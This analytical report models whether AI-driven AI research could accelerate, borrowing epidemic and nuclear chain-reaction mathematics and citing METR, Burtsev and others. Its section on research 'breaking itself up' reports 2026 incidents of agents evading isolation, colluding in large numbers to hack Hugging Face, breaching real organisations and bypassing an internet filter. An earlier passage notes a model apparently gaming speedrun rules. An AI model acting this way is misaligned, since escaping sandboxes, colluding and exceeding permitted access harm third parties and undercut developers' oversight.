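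Finally, growth may not be exponential. According to *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, a study of how epidemics begin, some epidemics grow more slowly than that from the start, and their multiplication factor m falls towards one as they spread. Fitting a single growth rate to such an epidemic gives an m that is too high for later generations. AI research may well behave the same way, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

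## Allowing for ideas that get used up

An epidemic slows down even without intervention because it runs out of people to infect. If AI research similarly runs out of easy improvements, its multiplication factor could rise above one and later fall back below it. Epidemiologists worked out the mathematics of such a rise and fall almost a century ago.

### An epidemic that runs out of people

In *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end well before there is nobody left to catch the disease. Textbooks teach a special case of their model called SIR, after its three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people can pass it on, and recovered people can do neither.

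Let m₀ be the multiplication factor at the start, when almost everyone is susceptible, and let s be the share of the population that is still susceptible. An infected person meets as many people late in the epidemic as early on, but meeting someone who has already had the disease causes no new infection. The factor at any moment is therefore

m = m₀ × s

With a starting factor of 2, m reaches one when half the population is still susceptible. In general, it reaches one when s = 1/m₀. The number of infected people peaks at that point.

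Infections continue after the peak. With m₀ = 2, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and those people go on to infect fewer than one other person each on average.

To find the total, let z be the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end. Each of those people had enough contact to infect m₀ others if everyone had been susceptible. Over the whole epidemic, the average person therefore has m₀ × z contacts that could have infected them. If contacts happen at random, the number for any one person follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is e^(−m₀z). The people with none are the ones who escape, and they make up a share 1 − z of the population. This gives the final-size equation:

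1 − z = e^(−m₀z)

For m₀ = 2 the solution is z = 0.80. The epidemic peaks when 50 per cent of people have caught the disease and ends when 80 per cent have. Epidemiologists call the difference the overshoot.

| Starting factor m₀ | Share infected by the peak | Share infected by the end | Factor at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 0.41 |
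| 3 | 67% | 94% | 0.18 |

The shares that escape in the first three rows (82, 42 and 20 per cent) equal the extinction probabilities for chains with Poisson offspring and the same factors. This is because a person's possible infectors, and the people who could have infected those infectors, form a chain running backwards in time, and the person escapes if that chain dies out.

The final-size equation does not include the generation interval, so a disease with the same m₀ and half the generation interval infects the same share of people in half the time.

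### Easy improvements as susceptible people

In AI research, the easy improvements that nobody has found yet correspond to susceptible people. A newly found improvement can lead to others, as a newly infected person can infect others. Once researchers have followed up every idea that came from it, it leads to no more, like a recovered patient.

Suppose there are 1,000 easy improvements and the factor starts at 2. The factor falls to one after 500 have been found, and the chain ends after about 800. A factor below one would therefore not mean that progress was about to stop, because about 300 more improvements are found after the factor reaches one. Human researchers, working outside the chain, could still find the remaining 200 or so.

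The comparison fails in at least three ways. The first is that a discovery can open up others, whereas an infection never creates a new person to infect. If each find in the example opens up half a new easy improvement on average, the stock shrinks half as fast, so the factor reaches one after 1,000 finds and the chain ends at about 1,600. If each find opens up one new easy improvement on average, the stock never shrinks, so depletion never ends the chain. The number of improvements each find opens up therefore matters as much as the size of the stock.

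Ideas also differ in difficulty, and researchers tend to find the easiest first. Suppose half of the 1,000 improvements are three times as easy to find as the other half, and the factor still starts at 2. It then falls to one after about 420 improvements instead of 500, and the chain ends after about 680.

The third difference is that nobody knows the size of the stock of undiscovered improvements, whereas health officials can count the people in a town. In principle, a research manager could estimate it from the fall in the factor. If m drops from 2 to 1.8 after 100 finds, and nothing else has changed, those finds have used up a tenth of the stock, which must have started at about 1,000. But the early fall is small, and a bottleneck elsewhere in the research process could also cause it.

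### A constant effect or a finite stock

In the growth equation used earlier, ideas get harder to find but never run out. The fishing-out effect, β, is constant, so the returns ratio, λ/β, never changes. If the loop starts above the threshold, only something outside the equation, such as a shortage of compute, can bring it below.

A finite stock behaves differently, because the difficulty rises more and more steeply as the stock runs out. Burtsev models this with a frontier, X, the level of capability at which the current research paradigm has nothing left to give. At capability x, the ease of making further progress is

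f(x) = (1 − x/X)^β

Here β sets the shape of the decline and is not the fishing-out effect. The hardening, the proportional rate at which this ease declines, is β/(X − x), which grows without limit as x approaches X. Burtsev's multiplication factor is the realised gain from better AI divided by hardening, so it becomes

a × χ × (X − x)/β

where a is the potential gain and χ is the fraction that reaches the next system. If a and χ stay fixed, the factor is proportional to the remaining room, X − x, just as m in an epidemic is proportional to the susceptible share. As long as the gain from better AI stays bounded, the factor must fall below one before capability reaches the frontier, and every supercritical spell ends.

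Burtsev's factor can rise before it falls, though. In his scenarios, χ starts at one half and climbs towards one as AI systems become more capable, so more of their help reaches their successors. In most of the scenarios, this effect is the stronger one at first, but the shrinking room for improvement later outweighs it.

On his scale, today's capability is 0, AGI is 0.5, ASI is 0.8 and X is 1. The scenarios differ only in the potential gain, a. The highest factors in the table follow from his formula, and the years are his results.

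| Scenario | Potential gain a | Highest factor | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Subcritical | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient take-off | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Without feedback, the speed of progress is proportional to the square of the remaining room. At the ASI mark, progress is one twenty-fifth as fast as at the start, so the second stretch takes 72 years.

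In the weak supercritical scenario, the factor is above one only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the capability scale, well before AGI. If the half-year feedback delay is ignored, progress speeds up by only about 2 per cent over that range. Yet AGI arrives in roughly half the time it would take without feedback, and ASI in roughly a quarter. Most of the benefit comes from feedback cancelling a slowdown. At 0.30 the speed is still close to its starting value, whereas without feedback it would have halved.

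In the rapid scenario, the factor stays above one until capability is 87 per cent of the way to the frontier, which is past both marks. This chain also ends, but only after everything people worry about has happened.

All of these years are illustrative. Burtsev chose the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts. He picked the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, and he says no direct estimates yet constrain a, β or the speed at which χ rises. The table does show how sensitive the dates are to the strength of feedback.

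Holding X fixed is another assumption, and it could fail if a new architecture or training method moves the frontier outwards. In the weak scenario, the factor has fallen to about 0.74 at the AGI mark. If a breakthrough then doubled X, the room left would triple and the factor would jump to about 2.2. Burtsev therefore expects that research could go through several supercritical episodes, each ending as researchers exhaust a paradigm.

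Births replenish the supply of people a disease can infect, much as new paradigms replenish research openings. Before vaccination, measles returned to large cities every few years because enough susceptible children had been born since the last epidemic. If births arrive steadily, the SIR model eventually settles at a level where the factor is one and new infections equal new susceptible people. The research equivalent would be a process that uses up openings as fast as new paradigms create them. Its pace would depend on how often new paradigms appear, and stronger AI feedback on the easy work would hardly change it. The comparison would fail if AI systems also became good at finding paradigms, because infections don't cause births.

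Cunningham and colleagues call temporary episodes of this kind "growth spurts". Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration applies at one moment, and the responses it depends on can weaken later. They add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

### Whether ideas are running out

The best-known evidence comes from the whole economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, measured how much growth each researcher produces. It found that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

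These results show that β is above zero in the fields that Bloom's group studied, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, but not that any stock of ideas is close to running out. Chip density kept growing at a fairly steady rate while the number of researchers also grew, which is what a constant β predicts. If a stock were nearly exhausted, effort would have to rise faster and faster to produce the same growth.

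Ideas do seem to get used up in some fields. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, tracks several long records of progress. One is the best proven limit on how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered its exponent from 2.81 in 1969 to 2.38 in 1990, but six improvements after 2010 took off only another 0.0024. The chess program Stockfish, by contrast, gained about 675 rating points between 2013 and 2026 from better software alone. Neither record includes the effort behind it, so neither gives a value for β, but the difference between them is a reason not to assume that ideas run out in the same way in every part of AI research.

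### Agents and the lowest apples

For AI, the more immediate question is which ideas its own agents can find. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, running code and experiments. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time by roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy said he had not found these improvements himself, but that they were not ground-breaking research.

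Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe such results with a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheaper to run but can reach only the low branches. Let h be the share of apples within its reach, H and A the spending on humans and agents, and u and v the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The share left on the tree is then

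h × e^(−uH − vA) + (1 − h) × e^(−uH)

Humans and agents both work on the first part of the tree, but only humans work on the second. Even unlimited spending on agents therefore leaves the second part, a share 1 − h of the tree, to humans.

Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the improvements and find them at five times the human rate per dollar. A company should spend on agents first, until a dollar spent on humans would find just as much, which happens when the agents have found 25 per cent of all improvements. Doubling the agents' budget from there would add only 9 percentage points. An agent that matches a person for a week can't match two people by running twice, because the first run has already found many of the improvements within its reach. Cunningham and Shetty loosely put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month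 in another.

The usual models of AI research predict a lasting rise in the speed of progress when AI improves. The apple-picking model instead predicts that each new generation of agents brings a one-off jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty expect overall progress to look smoother in practice, because new models appear often and because human discoveries can bring more ideas within the agents' reach, an effect their model leaves out.

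They also let the robot grow taller by eating the apples, so that the improvements found by one generation raise the reach of the next. The loop sustains itself if the density of apples just above the robot's current reach, multiplied by the height each apple adds, is greater than one. For example, if one more step of reach exposes two new improvements, and each adds 0.6 of a step to the next generation's reach, the product is 1.2. The number of apples left matters less than where they are on the tree. A bare stretch of trunk could stop the loop even if there were plenty of apples above it, and human researchers might then have to make the progress needed to reach them.

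In a July study, METR (2026) tested how far AI agents could get in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, competitors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR started six AI models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000, including computing costs.

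To compare the agents with people, METR interviewed two prolific competitors and had a language model estimate the work behind each past record. From this, METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget above which human work is better value.

The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that held up when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, while $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4 per cent faster. Most of their ideas were small adjustments to settings. The competition's maintainer described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" but thought about 70 per cent of them worth accepting.

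The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1 per cent gain costs a human only $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The figures also reflect METR's software for running the agents, which was wasteful, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks cheaper runs would make little difference to the largest gain the agents reached. That gain matters more than the dollar figures for the apple-picking model, which predicts a ceiling.

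The human half of the study fits less well with ideas running out. The effort needed for each 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Efficiency doubled with almost no rise in effort, so β was close to zero over this range. METR was surprised and doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates are also too rough to rule out a small β. A β of 0.2 would have raised the effort by only 15 per cent over the doubling, and the language model's estimate for one record was about 7 hours, while the competitor who made it reported 40.

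An earlier rise in cost was much larger. In the first months, each 1 per cent took only about $200 of human work, because competitors were bringing in techniques that already existed elsewhere. In April, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records and found that only one of the first 20 was an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Competitors seem to have run low on a finite stock of known techniques and moved on to new ideas, which cost about twelve times as much for each 1 per cent and have shown no clear sign of running out. The four records credited to AI systems by then were all shallow or moderate in depth, though METR noted that recent human records looked much the same.

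The best agents have improved since then. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the July study left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and tested only AI working alone. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports results for a version of the competition in which entrants improve only the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and Fable 5 closed 82 per cent. The gap between models is partly due to working time, since Fable 5 worked for almost nine days and GPT-5.5 for one. After 24 hours, the figures were 8, 16 and 41 per cent.

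Those results can't show that Fable 5 reaches ideas that people don't, because they are measured against a record that people had already set. Models may also have seen later solutions in their training data, a problem METR found when it started agents from an older NanoGPT record. A better sign that Fable can reach new ideas comes from another competition, to train an image classifier as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. As the title suggests, Fable may have exploited the rules in some of its work, and METR lists its claimed record as unacknowledged.

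## Allowing for limited resources and for reactions that break themselves up

A supercritical fission reaction can end in two ways. In a power reactor, the fuel runs down over months or years until the operators have to replace some of it. In a bomb, the reaction heats the material so fast that it expands. Neutrons then escape more easily, m falls below one, and the reaction stops with most of the fuel unused. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 split only about 1.4 per cent of its uranium, and the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki split about 17 per cent of its plutonium.

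Both bombs passed the threshold, so passing it is a poor guide to how much fuel a reaction will use. In the SIR model the generation interval does not affect the size of an epidemic, but in a bomb it strongly affects how much fuel is used, because the chain has to multiply before the material moves apart. Even a perfect estimate of m for AI research would therefore not be enough to predict how much progress would follow.

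A reaction that destroys the conditions it needs can start again if those conditions return. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon worked as natural reactors. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. The heat then boiled the water away, which stopped the reaction until the water returned.

### When thinking runs short of experiments

Compute is probably the closest thing to fuel in AI research. A company has a limited number of chips, and its researchers need them to test ideas, although research doesn't use chips up as a reactor uses up uranium. If AI systems supply a hundred times as much thinking while the number of chips stays the same, the effect on research depends on how well the extra thinking can replace experiments the company can't run.

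Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when the price of labour rises by one per cent relative to the price of compute. Inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one. The table shows a laboratory that produces 100 units of research from 100 units of labour and 100 of compute, then adds only labour. The figures come from the standard formula with equal weight on both inputs.

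| Elasticity of substitution | Research with twice the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 198 | 200 |
| 1 | 141 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 146 | 3,025 | no limit |

The last three rows differ by less than ten per cent when labour doubles, so they would be hard to tell apart in a modest trial. But with a hundred times the labour, an elasticity of 2 gives 15 times as much research as an elasticity of 0.5.

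*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to a loop in which AI can replace human researchers and compute is fixed. If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates when the returns ratio, r, is above one, as before. If the elasticity is exactly one, r has to be above one divided by labour's share of the research process, which is two when labour and compute matter equally. If the elasticity is below one, compute caps the research effort, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. But then a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

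To estimate the elasticity, they collected 27 observations of staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then measured how much compute per employee rose as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Counting raw compute, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

Their other specification assumes that researchers have to test improvements on models close to the size of the company's largest. Each test needs more compute as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements. The two results differ because a unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages,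 while models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

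The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices in another way. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, and their own condition all but rules out an explosion for values below one. The standard error is about 0.10, though, so the true value could easily be one. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

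Small experiments might get around the bottleneck. If researchers can learn what they need from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. An AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests could change it, but only if the improvements that help small models also help large ones.

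### Improvements that need larger models

Many of the most important algorithmic improvements seem to help large models far more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated that language models in 2023 needed 22,000 times less compute than models in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small language model, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed standard. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding rough estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

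Two changes whose benefits grow with scale could explain most of the difference. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute companies used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the switch at 352-fold. The other change was a better rule for balancing the size of a model against the amount of training data, which added a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could reconstruct.

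The exact figure of 352 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. The study also covers no improvements after 2023. But the measured gains of 7.9 and 29 already show that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

A loop running on fixed compute could therefore stall even if AI systems kept finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and efficiency. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further does nothing until the company buys more compute.

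Scale also affects which ideas researchers can find, because small experiments can miss algorithms that help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues think some algorithms may even make small models worse and large ones better.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows can credit research with gains that came from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a technique in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always about twice that of ordinary transformers, so by that measure it does not grow. A modeller who put the 63 per cent into the growth equation would be making this mistake.

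Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck may not be permanent. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because companies kept buying more compute, and a company with fixed compute might look for algorithms that suit small scale. The NanoGPT competition supports this to some extent, since its entrants have kept finding gains on fixed hardware.

### One part improves and another doesn't

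Even with enough compute, AI may help with only some of the work. This can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress on one necessary part outruns progress on another and the acceleration fades. Suppose building a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. The loop strength depends on the second process's share of total compute, because that share determines how much improving the process raises overall efficiency.

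| Efficiency of the second process | Total cost | Its share of the cost | Loop strength, if 1.5 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 75 | 1/3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 56.25 | 1/9 | 0.33 |

The loop starts out supercritical but no longer is by the time AI has doubled the efficiency of the second process. The total cost can never fall below 50. Growth in overall efficiency begins to slow even sooner than the table suggests, because each further gain in the second process also lowers the total cost by less.

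A spurt can also end because one process has little room left for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter how clever its improver is.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with new network designs, which take a lot of resources to test, than with making a trained model run faster. That would be unfortunate, because Gundlach and colleagues trace 72 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct to a single change of network design, from LSTMs to transformers.

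Human researchers can be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as a collection of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Even if AI could do its share of the tasks at unlimited speed, the human tasks would still cap the total. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, the cap is 5.9 times what the humans would achieve alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent. Each time the share of human-only tasks halves, the cap rises 5.9-fold.

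So an acceleration can continue despite complementary inputs if AI takes over new tasks fast enough and also becomes more efficient at the tasks it has already taken over. Without those efficiency gains, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments and training, so the bottlenecks described above are additional constraints.

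Narrow capability, the kind that helps AI research, can also accelerate without broad capability doing so, because the growth of broad capability depends too on how its response to algorithmic efficiency changes over time. Suppose the returns exponent, φ, is 1.1, so efficiency accelerates, but each one per cent gain in efficiency weakens that response by 0.2 per cent. The figure that must exceed one for broad capability to accelerate is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so broad capability grows more and more slowly.

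The most likely reason for such a weakening is a lack of data. Training code can be scored automatically, but good examples of many other kinds of work are scarce. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of web text looks like a one-off gain, but AI might help produce more practice tasks for models to train on later. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, data need not run short. Progress on narrow tasks could also help with other work. For example, an AI trying only to score well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

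### Letting chips and money into the loop

All these limits assume that compute stays fixed, or that it grows for reasons unrelated to AI. But better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and AI can also help design chips. A loop that can't sustain itself on fixed compute may be able to when these effects are included.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this wider loop in which the contributions add up. Suppose the loop strength on fixed compute is 0.6, and one per cent more capability brings a company 0.3 per cent more revenue. The company invests the revenue in training compute and data, and one per cent more of both raises capability by 1.2 per cent. This adds 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. If extra chips for research add another 0.18, the total is 1.14, and progress accelerates even though the original loop is well below one. This illustrative calculation assumes that the stock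 of compute and data grows in step with revenue. In practice, AI companies pay for much of their expansion with investors' money, so for now the revenue part of the loop depends largely on what investors expect.

Davidson and colleagues work this out for the whole economy. As with the two laboratories earlier, their combined system of research sectors can pass its threshold even when no sector does so alone. Whether the system passes depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise the findings in a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

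If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of 8 per cent doubles the economy's long-run growth rate and a share of only 13 per cent makes growth explosive. Automating tasks in hardware research has the largest effect, because research returns have diminished much more slowly there than elsewhere. Automating one such task contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

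The 13 per cent figure rests on the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, as in the third row of the first table, where extra labour never stops being useful. With an elasticity below one, a growing stock of AI workers would add less and less. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such bottlenecks are an important feature of the economics of AI. They find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset the bottlenecks, as in *Efficiency vs Capability*. They also warn that just above the threshold, output might take many decades to explode.

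Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress alone: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are judgements, not estimates from data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, since a company has to earn or raise the money and someone has to build the chips and data centres. The wider loops therefore make it more likely that AI research will eventually pass the threshold, but they do less to support a sudden explosion.

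### Could AI research break itself up?

A fission reaction ends when the energy it releases makes the fuel expand too much to sustain it. Something similar would happen in AI research if AI systems caused so much trouble that their developers couldn't continue, and some events of 2026 look like possible examples.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*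 (September 2026). Anthropic's models also breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents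 in the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The comparison between these pauses and the expansion of a bomb is this report's interpretation, not one made by the companies or the modellers. It fits in one important respect, because the behaviour of the AI systems themselves stopped the work, not a shortage of ideas or chips. Burtsev's multiplication factor can represent this effect through χ, the fraction of AI's help that reaches the next system. He notes that χ can fall if AI-written work can't run safely, and that human review and secure execution may become bottlenecks as the amount of work grows. A complete pause would reduce χ to zero for as long as it lasted.

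The comparison is poor in other respects. The material in a bomb expands regardless of what anyone wants, whereas the companies chose to stop, and a less cautious company could have carried on. A pause is therefore more like Fermi's group putting the cadmium back into the pile. The incidents happened in tests and training runs, and there is no sign that AI's contribution to AI research caused them. More capable agents may cause more trouble, but that would be true even if people did all the research.

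A pause also leaves earlier improvements intact. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a complete two-week stop leaves it about 4 per cent below where it would otherwise have been, and a three-month stop about 24 per cent below. Work can then resume where it stopped, as the reaction at Oklo did when the water returned. Pauses could permanently end a supercritical period only if each advance led to more lost time than the last. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and its September pause began without an end date, but two pauses at one company are too few to show a trend.

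Public opposition might also break up the reaction, more slowly, by limiting compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist* in which local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. A cancelled data centre may be harder to recover than two weeks of training. But people object to data centres whether or not AI is improving itself, and the world's stock of AI chips has kept growing fast.

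## Working out how fast growth follows once the factor passes one

A chain with m = 1.1 needs about seven generations to double, which takes a week if a generation lasts a day and seven years if it lasts a year. When a system has several feedback loops of very different lengths, a small share of slow feedback can determine how fast the whole system grows. This was true of Fermi's pile and is probably true of AI research.

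### Why the first pile took minutes to double

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they come out at once. In a graphite pile, a prompt neutron takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down and split another nucleus. The remaining 0.65 per cent of neutrons are delayed. Fragments of the split nucleus release them after anything from a fraction of a second to more than a minute, or about 13 seconds on average.

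In Chicago Pile-1, m was about 1.0006. If every neutron had been prompt, the neutron level would have risen by 0.06 per cent every thousandth of a second and doubled in about 1.2 seconds. The delayed neutrons lengthened the average interval to

0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

Dividing 0.0006 by 0.086 gives growth of 0.7 per cent a second, or a doubling time of about 99 seconds. This estimate is slightly too slow because it leaves out how widely the intervals vary. The Wallinga–Lipsitch equation includes that variation and gives about 77 seconds, which is between the one minute in Fermi's report and the two minutes in later accounts.

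The delayed neutrons, fewer than one in 150, therefore made the reaction grow over minutes rather than seconds. The prompt neutrons alone were subcritical, with a factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935 = 0.994. A prompt chain averaged about 170 fissions and then died out, usually within a second. The reaction kept growing only because delayed neutrons kept starting new chains.

### The second threshold

Prompt neutrons alone can sustain a chain once m × 0.9935 exceeds one, at about m = 1.0065. Physicists call this point prompt criticality. The table applies the same equation to several values of m, using standard figures for uranium-235.

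| m | Doubling time | Doubling time if every neutron were prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 77 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 1.003 | 5.5 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| 1.0065 | 0.6 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.18 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 1.02 | 0.05 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The doubling time falls smoothly as m passes 1.0065, but it falls about 130-fold between the first row and the third, while m rises by only 0.6 per cent. According to If Anyone Builds It, Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, and its radioactivity rose about 16,000-fold. If the unforeseen effect that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine had pushed m to 1.02, the same rise would have taken about 0.7 seconds.

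AI research could also have a second threshold. Suppose improvements lead to further improvements through two loops, one that takes a week and one that takes a year. In every row of the next table, each improvement leads to 1.2 others through the two loops combined.

| Returned after a week | Returned after a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 years |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 9 months |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 7 weeks |

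So a modeller who knew only that the factor was 1.2 couldn't say whether progress would double in years or weeks. In the first two rows, the weekly loop would die out if the yearly loop didn't keep restarting it. In the last row, the weekly loop sustains itself and the yearly loop hardly matters.

### How long the loops in AI research take

Ord gives rough orders of magnitude for the length of three loops, and chip plants belong between the last two:

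- An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions, in seconds.
- A better method of pretraining takes months to produce a better model.
- A new chip plant takes years to build.
- A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades to develop.

The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI research more productive. Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks an agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold might improve for a while, but would be very unlikely to take off without changes to the underlying model. In reactor terms, he expects the fast loops to be subcritical on their own. This is a plausible judgement, but the gap between the two thresholds is unknown. The gap is narrow in a reactor because few neutrons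 are delayed, but it is much wider in AI research if pretraining and chips provide most of the feedback.

AI can also shorten the loops, whereas Fermi could not change how quickly fission fragments released delayed neutrons. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current intervals, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it. This would be useful even if nobody could yet estimate m, because a falling interval would itself be a warning.

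### Slow growth just above the threshold, and a limit further up

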